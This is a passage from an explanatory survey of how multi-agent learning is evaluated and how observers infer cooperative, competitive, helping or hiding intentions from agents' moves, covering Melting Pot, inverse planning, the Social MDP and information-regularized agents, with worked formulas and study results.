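Melting Pot's main score would reward the clique policy for that, because it measures how well agents do among strangers, including how well they exploit them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* therefore suggests also measuring the background population's return. In the example, the trusting stranger earns 0 with the clique policy and 30 with either of the others.

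The trained agents in that study had the opposite problem. Some received a shared reward during training, while others received only their own. In two games, one based on the Stag Hunt, two of the three learning methods produced shared-reward agents that did about as well as the selfish ones among familiar partners but scored closer to random play in the tests with strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. On average, though, the strangers earned more with the shared-reward agents than with the selfish ones.

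Nor was selfish training always better for the agents themselves. In Clean Up, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random.

Another Melting Pot test, called universalization, fills every player slot with copies of a single policy. Policies that depend on a fixed division of labour score badly on it. A group with some full-time cleaners and some full-time harvesters may do well in the river game, but copies of a harvester would leave the river dirty and copies of a cleaner would leave the apples uneaten. A low score can therefore mean that a policy is specialised rather than exploitative.

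### What makes a test social

How well the clique policy does against the policy that copies its partner's last move depends on which strangers it meets. If all the strangers cooperate unconditionally, the clique policy wins by 40 points to 30. If a fraction $q$ of them are replaced with strangers that never forgive a defection, it averages $40-27q$ points and falls behind the copying policy once $q$ exceeds about 0.37.

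*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines social intelligence as an agent's expected reward over a weighted set of environments and a weighted set of other agents, so changing either set of weights changes what the test measures. The definition covers ability but not motive, and it separates being socially intelligent from being sociable, so a generous agent that earns little gets a low score.

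In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a circular problem in choosing the other agents for a test. We need to know how capable those agents are to know how demanding the test is, but measuring their capability takes another social test. They discuss a proposal that starts with very simple agents and repeatedly selects those that do best among the others, so that each generation provides a harder test for the next. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to carry out.

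Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose several properties for judging whether a test is social and useful:

- **Action dependency:** the tested agent acts differently when other agents replace the ones around it.
- **Reward dependency:** its reward changes too. A positive correlation between two agents' rewards indicates common interests, and a negative one indicates opposed interests.
- **Anticipation:** an agent does better with a partner, or against an opponent, whose behaviour it can predict than with or against one that acts at random.
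- **Discrimination and grading:** different agents get different scores, and these put them in a consistent order. A test in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A cannot rank them.
- **Symmetry:** an agent's score does not depend on which player's position it takes.

An example shows why correlated rewards are not enough. Two agents solve separate mazes, and each receives the average of their two scores. Their rewards are perfectly correlated, but neither agent can affect what the other does.

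The same example shows that anticipation needs support from another property. For two teammates, they measure it as

$$\tfrac14\bigl[R_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)+R_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)-R_1(\pi_1,\text{random})-R_2(\text{random},\pi_2)\bigr],$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards of the players in the two positions. Suppose a competent agent scores $x$ in its maze and a random one scores 0. Two competent agents receive $x$ each, while a competent agent paired with a random one receives $x/2$. The formula gives $\tfrac14(2x-x)=x/4$, a positive score for anticipation between agents that never interact. Action dependency catches the mistake, since fixed policies would make the same moves in their own mazes whoever was in the other one.

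### Measuring how agents work together

Even when agents affect one another, their total reward may not show whether they get in each other's way. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose measuring interference, completion of shared tasks, division of labour, and wasted effort as well as reward.

Their main testbed is a board with tasks scattered across it, and all agents share the same reward. Agents choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. If several choose the same task at once, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers count the tasks that more than one agent chose (conflicts), the agents that lost a turn (forced idleness), and the different tasks that agents ended up with (assignment diversity).

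Counting only conflicts or only lost turns can mislead. If five agents all choose the same task, there is one conflict and four agents lose a turn. If three choose one task and two choose another, there are two conflicts, but only three agents lose a turn.

Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of learning methods on the same boards and found 121 cases in which average returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of these cases, one method produced at least twice as much forced idleness as the other, and in 31, one produced at least twice as many conflicts. Comparing returns alone would not have revealed these differences, though some may be small in absolute terms because conflicts can be rare.

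Low interference isn't necessarily a good sign either. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, one method produced almost no blocked moves, largely because its robots got very little done, making only 0.12 deliveries per episode. With another method, robots blocked each other about 14 times as often but made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

To test whether conflicts persisted because the reward did not discourage them, the researchers retrained three methods with a penalty of 1 point for each agent that lost a turn. Conflict rates fell by 22%, 12% and 4%, while the return from the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4%. Even with the penalty, one method produced about three times as many conflicts as another. All the agents were working for the same total reward, so these conflicts were not a sign of competition.

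## Inferring a cooperative or competitive plan from an agent's moves

An observer can learn more about an agent's aims from inverse planning than from counting conflicts. Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goal by finding the goal that would make its actions sensible. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that Alice knew the Mexican truck was there and preferred it, since the longer walk would otherwise make little sense.

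Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use inverse planning to decide between their cooperative and competitive planners, which they call modes. Each mode gives a probability for every move a player could make, so the observer can compare the two modes' probabilities for the moves the player actually made.

### Planning as one group

In cooperative mode, a player imagines a single agent that controls both players and works out what that agent would do. The imagined group agent maximises the same weighted sum of the players' points as on the two-by-two board:

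$$U_G=wU_1+(1-w)U_2.$$

The value of a joint move $(a_1,a_2)$ in state $s$ is what the group earns this turn plus the discounted value of the best joint move next turn:

$$Q_G(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\Bigl[U_G+\gamma\max_{a_1',a_2'}Q_G(s',a_1',a_2')\Bigr].$$

The group agent doesn't always pick the best joint move. It follows a softmax rule, which makes better moves exponentially more likely:

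$$\pi_G(a_1,a_2\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q_G(s,a_1,a_2)}.$$

A real player controls only itself, so it adds up the probabilities of all the joint moves that contain each of its own actions, and chooses according to the totals:

$$\pi_1^G(a_1\mid s)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_G(a_1,a_2\mid s).$$

The strip below shows how this works. It is two squares longer than the earlier one, so each player is two steps from the shared goal and three from its private goal.

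```
a  .  .  A  .  *  .  B  .  .  b
```

Assume that players can only step in towards the centre, step out towards their private goal, or wait. With $w=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the best plan is for one player to wait for a turn and then walk to the centre while the other walks out. The group pays for one move on the first turn and two on the second. On the third, it pays for two more and collects both prizes:

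$$-0.5+0.9(-1)+0.9^2(9)=5.89.$$

The next table gives the value of each joint first move and the probability that the group agent chooses it when $\beta=4$. Each probability covers both ways of assigning the two moves to the players.

| One player | The other player | Value to the group | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits | Steps out | 5.89 | 50% |
| Steps in | Steps out | 5.84 | 41% |
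| Steps out | Steps out | 5.39 | 3.4% |
| Waits | Waits | 5.30 | 2.4% |
| Steps in | Waits | 5.21 | 3.2% |
| Steps in | Steps in | 3.69 | 0.004% |

When A follows only its own part of this plan, it steps out 49% of the time, waits 29% and steps in 22%. The group agent would send both players inwards about once in 27,000 turns, but two players who each draw their own part separately will both step in about once in 20 turns.

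Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two kinds of learning to reduce this problem. When several plans are equally good for both players, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise, the group agent adds a bonus to joint moves the pair has made before. When the plans divide the points unequally, each player infers the $w$ that best explains the pair's moves in the previous round and uses it to plan the next one. If each player expects the other to go round, they will fail at first, and the one who holds out longer ends up with the larger share. A learned $w$ also carries over to new boards, since it isn't tied to particular squares.

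### Planning against a partner

In competitive mode, if player A assumes that player B is competing too, A could reason forever, predicting what B predicts A will do, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues limit this reasoning with level-k planning, in which a player at each level chooses the best response to a player one level below.

A level-0 player heads for its goal as if it were alone on the board. A level-1 player expects its partner to do that, and treats the partner's predicted moves as part of the environment:

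$$Q_1^{k}(s,a_1)=\sum_{s'}P_{k-1}(s'\mid s,a_1)\Bigl[U_1+\gamma\max_{a_1'}Q_1^{k}(s',a_1')\Bigr].$$

Here $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of each next state if the partner plans at level $k-1$. The player again chooses by the softmax rule. The experiments used level 1, and higher levels gave similar results.

On the longer strip, a level-0 B steps in 94% of the time. For a level-1 A, stepping in is then worth 2.97 points, waiting 0.15 and stepping out −0.64. With $\beta=4$, A steps in more than 99.99% of the time.

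Competitive players can also learn. They improve their predictions by noting which moves have worked for the partner, and they become more likely to repeat their own moves that led to a goal. Two selfish players can therefore settle on a convention when it suits them both.

### An inference over three moves

With several moves to go on, Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's starting confidence in each planning mode $I$ by the probability of every observed move under that mode:

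$$P(I\mid a_1,\ldots,a_T)\propto P(I)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,I).$$

Here $a_t$ is the watched player's move on turn $t$. Suppose B walks straight to its private goal, while A steps in, waits beside the centre for one turn, and enters just as B arrives. An observer who starts undecided about A and uses the same settings as before would reason as follows.

| Turn | A's move | Probability if cooperative | Probability if competitive | Confidence that A is cooperative |
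| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steps in | 22% | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 2 | Waits | 99.8% | 2.7% | 89% |
| 3 | Enters the centre | 97% | Almost 100% | 89% |

Almost all of the evidence for cooperation comes from the wait. Both players score on the third turn, but this barely affects the observer's confidence, because a competitive A would also have entered the centre by then.

The wait is strong evidence of cooperation only because of the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, entering at once is worth 9 points to a competitive A, and entering a turn later is worth 8.1. If $\gamma$ were 1, A would lose nothing by waiting, since B cannot finish the round on the next turn. A competitive A would then wait about half the time, and a wait would favour cooperation by only about 2 to 1, instead of 38 to 1. The rules of the game don't penalize delay, so the observer's confidence depends on how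 impatient it assumes the player is.

### How careful is the player?

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably a player picks the more valuable move. If two moves differ in value by one point, the odds of choosing the better one are $e^{\beta}$ to 1. That is about 55 to 1 at $\beta=4$, the value Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used, and 2.7 to 1 at $\beta=1$.

Changing $\beta$ can reverse the verdict on A:

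| After A has... | Confidence that A is cooperative, $\beta=4$ | Confidence that A is cooperative, $\beta=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepped in | 18% | 22% |
| Stepped in and waited | 89% | 43% |
| Stepped in, waited and entered | 89% | 32% |

At $\beta=1$, a competitive player would often wait by mistake, so the wait is weaker evidence of cooperation. Confidence falls again on the last turn because a cooperator this careless would often delay instead of finishing.

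An observer is especially likely to misjudge a clumsy cooperator. If A is cooperative but chooses with $\beta=1$, it will enter the centre too early on the second turn about one time in 20, leaving B with nothing. An observer who assumes $\beta=4$ expects a cooperator to do that only one time in 200,000. After a single slip, the observer would be almost certain that A was competing.

One remedy is to estimate $\beta$ from moves where cooperation isn't at issue, such as when the agent walks to a goal with nobody else on the board. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) instead presents a method for zero-sum games that uses a single record of play to infer both the players' rewards and how noisily they choose. The method has to fix the overall scale of the rewards in advance because, under a softmax rule, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the probability of every move unchanged.

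### Thirty rounds with the same partner

To compare the model with human play, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited about 50 pairs of people online for each of four boards, two of which were coordination games and two social dilemmas. After completing a tutorial alone, participants played thirty rounds on one board with the same partner and received a bonus proportional to their points. The researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal, and analysed only the pairs that finished all thirty rounds.

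Some pairs settled on a cooperative plan on every board. Most pairs cooperated often in the coordination games, though a minority seldom managed to. In the dilemmas, most pairs seldom cooperated.

Before each round, the model inferred the players' intentions and conventions from their earlier rounds and predicted whether both would score. The researchers also tested two reduced models, one that always planned competitively and one that always planned cooperatively. The table shows how strongly each model's predicted rate of cooperation correlated with the actual rate across pairs.

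| Board | Full model | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination: both must go the same way round | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination: second board | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Dilemma: one player must go round the other | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Dilemma: second board | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The competitive model did fairly well in the coordination games, where selfish players also gain by coordinating. On the second dilemma board, neither reduced model could predict which pairs would cooperate.

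The full model's correlations are weak evidence that people plan the way it does. A rule that predicts each round will turn out like the one before would get each pair's number of cooperative rounds right to within about one over thirty rounds, without representing anybody's intentions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not compare their model with such a rule. Their results do show that the model needs both modes.

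Changing the board between rounds is a better test, because players can't repeat their earlier moves. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* reports that anonymous partners still reciprocated when the game changed after every interaction. They must have carried over something more general than a route, though it could have been an expectation about the partner rather than concern for the partner.

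### Judging other people's moves

Kleiman-Weiner also tested the inference directly by showing people one or more turns of a game and asking how cooperative each player was. When both players stepped towards their private goals, people judged them cooperative after that one move. When both went for the centre and collided, people judged them competitive. If one of them then waited, people changed their minds about that player but still saw the other as uncooperative.

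Another board worked like a four-way stop, where one player has to let the other through. Across the two boards, the model's predictions correlated at 0.9 with people's judgements. Its main error was to rate players as too cooperative after a collision on the second board. Kleiman-Weiner suggests that the model may have carried over too much confidence from the previous turn, when both players had waited. Or people may have been judging whether the two were acting as a coordinated group, rather than whether each meant well.

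This experiment is closer to the problem of reading intentions than the thirty-round one, but it measures the model's agreement with human observers rather than its accuracy, and the model and the observers could make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, one could apply the model to agents trained with a known weight on their partner's points.

### Agents that fit neither plan

Bayes' rule divides the observer's confidence among the listed explanations, even if all of them are wrong. For example, an agent on the longer strip that has never learned to move will wait on the first turn. A cooperative planner would wait on that turn 29% of the time and a competitive one almost never would, so after one turn the observer would favour cooperation by more than 20,000 to 1.

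It helps to add a third explanation, that the agent is inert. Suppose the observer gives this a 5% chance and splits the rest equally between cooperation and competition. If A and B both stand still for one turn, the observer should be 27% confident that A is inert, rising to 56% after a second such turn. The list of explanations could also include agents that choose at random, repeat a habit, or aim to help or hinder someone. With three or more agents, the list has to grow anyway because, as *Theory of Minds* (2019) points out, the choice is no longer simply whether to cooperate or compete.

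An agent may also have a false belief. If A doesn't know that its private goal exists, it will walk to the centre however much it cares about B. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a similar softmax rule but infers an agent's beliefs together with its goals. This allows for such mistakes, but it also means that more explanations fit the same few moves.

The observer also needs to know what else the agent could have done. Chen and colleagues point out that two people who share a burrito seem close, but less so if the food truck was about to shut or they were short of money. A grid's rules define the available moves, but in everyday life observers must think of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues therefore used a language model to propose actions that people in short stories might have taken instead, and to rate the effort and social risk of each action. Their inverse-planning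 model treats each pair as a single "we-agent", for whom close contact is uncomfortable unless the two are intimate. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, they used this inverse-planning model to predict what people would infer about a pair's desires, surroundings and relationship.

### Selfish reasons for a cooperative plan

A selfish player may follow a cooperative plan if it expects to meet its partner again. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, another layer chooses between the cooperative and competitive modes, for example by copying the mode it infers in the partner, which would suit such a player well. But a player in the competitive mode considers only the current round, so the model doesn't treat far-sighted selfishness as a separate explanation of cooperative moves.

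Agents can also coordinate well without sharing interests. In the simulations in *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), predators trained on individual rewards learned to coordinate robustly. When predators shared rewards, some left the work to others, and coordination stopped improving beyond a small group size. Skilful joint hunting was therefore better evidence of individual rewards than of shared ones.

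One might hope to avoid the two-way choice by inferring the weight $\lambda$ that a player puts on its partner's points. On the nine-square strip, suppose B always goes out and A can either go out or go in. Going out is better for A by

$$(7+7\lambda)-(9-\lambda)=8\lambda-2.$$

If A never makes mistakes and always goes out, the observer learns only that $\lambda$ is at least 0.25. If A does make mistakes, the observer can learn more from how often they happen, but that also depends on $\beta$. A player with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ goes out 88% of the time, and so does a player with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=\tfrac13$, who cares twice as much but chooses less carefully. Because the two players go out at the same rate, the observer couldn't distinguish them however many rounds of this kind they played.

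The same difficulty arises in Markov games generally. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) derives conditions under which equilibrium play determines the players' rewards, and shows that when these fail, an observer can recover only a set of possible reward functions. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses an assumption that makes the problem easier, that a reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. That assumption doesn't hold on the strip. A's reward for going in depends on whether B goes in at the same time, which is part of what makes the game a dilemma.

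### Planning together or valuing the same reward

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues distinguish their cooperative mode from a social preference. A player with a social preference values the joint score but still plans as an individual, predicting what its partner will do and choosing the best reply. A player in cooperative mode makes a plan for both players, intending to do its own part and intending that its partner do the rest. The plan includes what each should do if the first attempt fails.

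An individual planner can make the same moves as a joint planner if it has certain expectations about the other agent. Suppose that on the longer strip A values both scores equally and plans as an individual. If A expects B to walk out, it will wait or step in, as a joint planner might. If A expects B to rush for the centre, it does best to stand still, because it cannot reach its private goal in time and moving would only lose it points. An observer can't tell from these moves which way A is planning without knowing what A expects of B.

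The difference between individual and joint planners is easier to see over repeated rounds of a game with several equally good plans. In the hallway game of Ho and colleagues, both players always wanted to arrive together and only had to pass on different rows. Suppose one passes through the centre while the other takes the top row. If both are individual planners, each expects the other to repeat its move on the next round. The centre player then finds the centre and bottom rows equally good, and the top player finds the top and bottom rows equally good. If both choose at random, they keep the same arrangement a quarter of the time, find a new one half the time, and collide a quarter of the time. Joint planners treat the successful arrangement as the pair's norm and keep to it.

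People changed rows about as rarely as the joint planners in the simulations, and much less often than the individual planners. Their number of collisions fell between those of the two models and differed significantly from both. Ho and colleagues consider this consistent with imperfect norm learning. But an individual planner that broke ties by repeating whatever had worked last time would also keep to its row. The experiment is therefore evidence against planners that choose at random between equally good replies, but only weak evidence against individual planning in general.

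Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, compared the two ideas in a video game played in open space. Three hunters chased one, two or four stags that could outrun them, and every touch earned the whole team a point. Some simulated hunters simply shared this reward. Others used an "Imagined We" method:

1. Each hunter keeps a probability for each stag being the one that "we" are after.
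2. It draws a stag according to these probabilities, works out how the team should chase it, and carries out its own part.
3. It watches what all three hunters do and updates the probabilities.

With one stag, the reward-sharing hunters and the "Imagined We" hunters follow the same learned policy, so an observer could not tell them apart by their moves. As the number of stags increased, the reward-sharers earned less, while the "Imagined We" hunters' score stayed about level. Eleven teams of three students did best of all with four stags.

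Both kinds of simulated hunter gave the joint reward equal weight, so that weight cannot explain their different results. Training may partly explain them. The reward-sharers had to learn a separate policy for each larger number of stags, whereas the "Imagined We" hunters reused the one-stag policy and were built to assume that the team was after a single target. Better-trained reward-sharers might have learned to agree on a target too. People were more flexible than the planners when there were two stags. Tang and colleagues suggest that people may have seen no need to send all three hunters after a stag that two could control.

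*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) extends the comparison to teams that mix humans and agents. The "Imagined We" hunters could cooperate with human teammates, but the reward-sharers could not. Human observers also rated every hunter in the human and "Imagined We" teams as contributing a lot to a catch, even those far from the prey.

Philosophers often require more of a joint intention than a well-fitting plan. Kleiman-Weiner cites Michael Bratman's conditions that each person intends that they act together, that each intends this to happen through plans that mesh, and that all of this is common knowledge between them. In the grid model, each player imagines the group agent privately, so two players would make the same moves even if neither knew that the other was imagining it too.

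## Helping, hindering, concealing and choosing sides

Neither the cooperative nor the competitive planner accounts for an agent that gives up its own points just to hold its partner back. A competitive planner blocks its partner only if it gains from blocking, so it would not walk across the board to close its partner's only passage if it had nothing to gain there.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, turned helping and hindering into goals that an observer can infer. Their social agent $j$ has the reward

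$$U_j=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[U_i]-c(a_j),$$

where $U_i$ is what its partner earns after paying for its own moves, and $c(a_j)$ is the cost of $j$'s action: 1 point for a move and 0.1 for staying put. A helper has a positive $\lambda$ and a hinderer a negative one. This is the weight that experimenters set in training, except that the social agent has no prize of its own to collect.

The study used a small maze containing a flower and a tree. A small agent wants to reach one of the two, but about 40% of its moves fail. A large agent never fails and can push the small one around. In half of the 24 scenarios it can also push a boulder. The large agent's goal may be to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. Twenty adults watched each scenario up to each of four points, and each time chose one of these four goals for the large agent.

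To recognise help, an observer must also infer what the small agent wants. Suppose the observer is 70% confident that the small agent wants the flower rather than the tree, and the large agent then pushes it towards the flower and away from the tree. If only a helper would push the small agent towards what it wants, and only a hinderer would push it away, the observer should be 70% confident that the push was help. The small agent then turns back towards the tree. If an agent that wanted the flower would do that 5% of the time and one that wanted the tree would do it 90% of the time, the observer's confidence that it wants the flower falls to 11%. Confidence that the large agent was helping also falls to 11%, although the large agent has not moved again.

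Ullman and colleagues compared this kind of inference with a model that uses only movement cues. The cue model had ten cues, such as the distance between the agents and the distance from each agent to each object, and the researchers fitted its weights to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with those answers.

| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
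| --- | --- | --- |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue-based model was slightly better at predicting when people would say that the agent wanted an object. The two models were equally good at separating social goals from object goals (0.84), but inverse planning was better at telling helping from hindering (0.73, against 0.44 for the cue-based model). This is probably because none of the ten cues records which object the small agent wants, so a model that adds up cues treats a push towards the flower the same way whether or not the small agent wants the flower.

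The cue model also did poorly in new kinds of scenarios. Its correlation with people's answers fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, and to 0.36 when they did the reverse. The researchers tuned the planning model too, by choosing ranges for its reward parameters that suited their scenarios.

The planning model's inferences differed from people's judgements about small favours. In one scenario, the large agent pushes the small one a single step towards the flower and then leaves for the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because the small agent was nearly at the flower and a helper could have avoided the move. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with a goal they think is out of reach, which the model's helper would never do.

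These correlations measure agreement with viewers, not accuracy. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, could also check accuracy because they gave their animated agents known goals. The agents move around a flat scene with walls that can block them, and can grab and drag objects. Across 100 test videos, people identified the relation between the agents (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time.

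The videos that best separate the two approaches show two agents that want the same object in different places. A neural network that relied mainly on motion patterns got the relation wrong in all of these, often mistaking competition for collaboration. Two agents in a tug-of-war hold the same object and move together, much like two agents carrying it. A planning model that also simulated the physics got the relation right 91% of the time, though this category contained few videos. It identified the agents' exact goals less often, 59% of the time compared with 76% for people, and often mistook a rival that wanted the object for an agent that only wanted to obstruct.

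### Five ways to treat a partner

A single weight on the partner's reward also ignores how the partner behaves in return. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) presents the Social MDP, a model with five social goals taken from microsociology, the study of face-to-face interaction. The name comes from the Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent.

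Two robots share a 10-by-10 grid with an axe, a log, a water bucket, a tree and a construction site. Each has a physical goal, which is to push a particular object to one of the two places. Each may also have a social goal towards the other robot. Robot $i$'s reward is

$$R_i=r(g_i)+\xi_{ij}-c(a_i),$$

where $r(g_i)$ is the reward for its physical goal, $\xi_{ij}$ is the social term and $c(a_i)$ is again 1 for a move and 0.1 for waiting. The physical reward is 1.25 at the goal and falls by 0.25 for each step of distance, reaching zero five steps away. Within that range, a step closer costs 0.9 points more than waiting and adds 0.25 points on every later turn, so it pays for itself after four turns.

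| Social goal | What the social term adds |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperation | The partner's estimated reward |
| Conflict | Minus the partner's estimated reward |
| Competition | The partner's reward if the partner is cooperating or exchanging; minus that reward if the partner is competing or in conflict |
| Coercion | The robot's own physical reward a second time, plus or minus the partner's reward, depending on how the partner behaves |
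| Exchange | The partner's reward, plus a small extra weight on its physical goal; possible only if the partner also wants to exchange |

To use these rewards, each robot has to estimate the other's goals, and the estimates are nested:

1. A level-0 robot has only a physical goal and plans as if alone.
2. A level-1 robot has a social goal too, but assumes that its partner is at level 0. It infers the partner's physical goal from its moves.
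3. A level-2 robot assumes that its partner is at level 1, so it infers both what the partner wants and how the partner means to treat it. It then predicts the partner's next move and chooses its own.

At level 1, conflict and competition add the same term to the robot's reward, so an observer could not distinguish them by watching the robot's moves. At level 2, a robot that competes with a cooperative partner has the same reward as one that cooperates with it. The two robots would act differently only if the partner turned hostile.

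The robots' physical goals are either the same or different, and each robot has one of the five social goals or none, which makes $2\times 6\times 6=72$ scenarios. In the video of each scenario, a level-2 model controlled the yellow robot. Twelve people watched each video and rated after every action how likely each interaction was. The table shows how often people and three models identified the intended interaction.

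| Social goal | People | Social MDP | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation | 93.4% | 84.5% | 76.3% | 46.1% |
| Conflict | 95.2% | 85.1% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| Competition | 62.3% | 47.1% | 26.1% | 12.7% |
| Coercion | 72.4% | 65.1% | 28.3% | 15.6% |
| Exchange | 87.6% | 81.4% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Overall | 82.3% | 72.6% | 45.7% | 25.2% |

The Social MDP's ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.86 for cooperation to 0.64 for competition and coercion. The ordinary inverse-planning model, from Ullman and colleagues, had only helping and hindering as social goals, so its low scores on the other three kinds of interaction are unsurprising. The comparison is fairer for cooperation and conflict, where the Social MDP's lead is modest.

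The Social MDP also had an advantage because the same kind of model had produced the behaviour it was classifying, but it still identified competition less than half the time. The overlapping rewards may partly explain this, since people also found competition hardest to identify. In one scenario with no social interaction, people recognised that there was none, while the model assigned about 60% confidence to the robots competing.

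A robot with a fixed goal of helping its partner keeps helping even if the partner starts doing something harmful. In a follow-up, *Zero-Shot Linear Combinations of Grounded Social Interactions with Linear Social MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2023) let a robot combine several social goals and shift the weight between them according to what its partner seems to be pursuing. They ran one of the 180 new scenarios three times with the same starting positions and goals, changing only how deeply the robots reasoned. The yellow robot competed for the water when it assumed the red one was asocial. With one more level of reasoning, it could recognise an offer to cooperate, and the two cooperated. At the deepest level, they exchanged objects but came into conflict towards the end. An agent may therefore switch from competing to cooperating because it has a better model of its partner, without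 any change in its goals.

Weights on agents' rewards may not capture every feature of a relationship. Chen and colleagues argue that they do not capture the difference between formal and intimate relationships, which affects how people behave together but is not a matter of how much they care about each other's welfare.

### Inferring who is on whose side

With three agents, an observer has to ask who is cooperating with whom. Three agents can divide into teams in five ways: all together, all separate, or any pair with the third left out. Five agents can divide in 52 ways, and ten in 115,975.

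*Theory of Minds* represents these possibilities by combining three operations. One finds the best reply for a single agent. Another finds a joint plan for a team, which maximises the team's total reward. The third replaces an agent with a fixed policy, so the remaining agents can treat it as part of the board. To plan for A against a team of B and C, for example:

1. Give A a simple policy, such as acting at random, and make it part of the board.
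2. Find the joint plan for B and C in the two-player game that remains.
3. Make B and C part of the board, following that plan, and find A's best reply.

The same operations can represent an agent that expects betrayal. For example, A can plan its reply to a partner that appears to belong to the group but is acting against it. The observer treats each structure as a possible explanation of the moves and updates its confidence in each, as it does with two planning modes.

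The researchers tested this with three hunters on a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter who catches a hare earns 1 point. A stag runs from nearby hunters and takes at least two to catch, but the hunters who catch it split 20 points. Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes. At three moments in each scene, all before any hunter had caught anything, they judged whether each pair of hunters was cooperating.

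The model's team judgements correlated with people's at 0.90 when it averaged over all the possible structures, and at 0.86 when it used only the most likely one. A single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, A seemed to be following B to a stag, then turned back for a hare, and both people's and the model's judgements changed. In another scene, people inferred cooperation sooner than the model did, perhaps because they expected it from the start. Otherwise, people's judgements tended to change more slowly than the model's and to be less extreme.

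People also predicted the hunters' next moves. The averaging model reached a correlation of 0.74 on this task, compared with 0.38 for a model in which every hunter planned only for itself. This result supports including joint plans, but the study did not test a simple rule based on whether hunters were approaching the same stag. Such a rule might have done well, because hunters had to converge to cooperate. The researchers acknowledge that the rule would fail on boards where one agent helps from a distance, such as by holding a door open.

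An observer can recognise a team without knowing why an agent joined it. Two hunters that catch a stag earn 10 points each, while a hare is worth 1, so even a selfish hunter should go for the stag if it trusts its companion. If a third hunter joins the catch, each gets only 6.7 points, which gives a selfish pair a reason to leave the third out.

### Training agents to reveal or hide their goals

All these methods assume that the agent isn't choosing its moves with an observer in mind. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to make their goals easier or harder to read. They added a term to the ordinary reward:

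$$J=\mathbb{E}[r]+\kappa\,I(A;G\mid S).$$

Here $I(A;G\mid S)$ is the mutual information between the agent's action $A$ and its goal $G$, given the state $S$. It measures how much an observer who knows the agent's policy could learn about the goal from its actions. A positive $\kappa$ rewards revealing the goal and a negative one rewards hiding it. The mutual information is an average over the goals, states and actions that occur:

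$$I(A;G\mid S)=\mathbb{E}_{g,s,a}\bigl[\log_2\pi_g(a\mid s)-\log_2\pi_0(a\mid s)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_g$ is the agent's policy when its goal is $g$, and $\pi_0$ is the average of its policies over all goals. The more the policy for one goal differs from that average, the more each action reveals.

An agent in a grid world may be equally likely to be heading for a goal on its left or one on its right. If it always steps towards its goal, its next step gives an observer one bit of information, which is enough to identify the goal. If it steps towards its goal 90% of the time and towards the other goal otherwise, the step gives 0.53 bits. If it goes up whichever goal it has, the step gives no information about the goal.

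The researchers also tried the mutual information between goal and position, for observers that can see where an agent is but not what it does. This gave similar results, because an agent's moves determine its position on a grid without chance events.

In the first experiment, a leader on a 5-by-5 grid knows which of the two top corners earns 1 point and which loses 1 point. If it starts in the middle of the bottom row, it needs four moves up and two sideways, in any order. A leader trained to reveal its goal goes sideways at once, while one trained to hide it makes all four upward moves first. Both take six moves, so counting the points an agent gives up would not distinguish them.

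The researchers then froze the leader's policy and trained a second agent, which had to work out the goal by watching the leader. When the leader hid the goal, the watcher took about 30% longer to reach it than when the leader revealed it, and the leader arrived first more often, by a similar margin. These figures come from the best of ten watchers trained with each leader. Results for leaders without the extra term fell in between, somewhat closer to those for leaders that revealed their goals.

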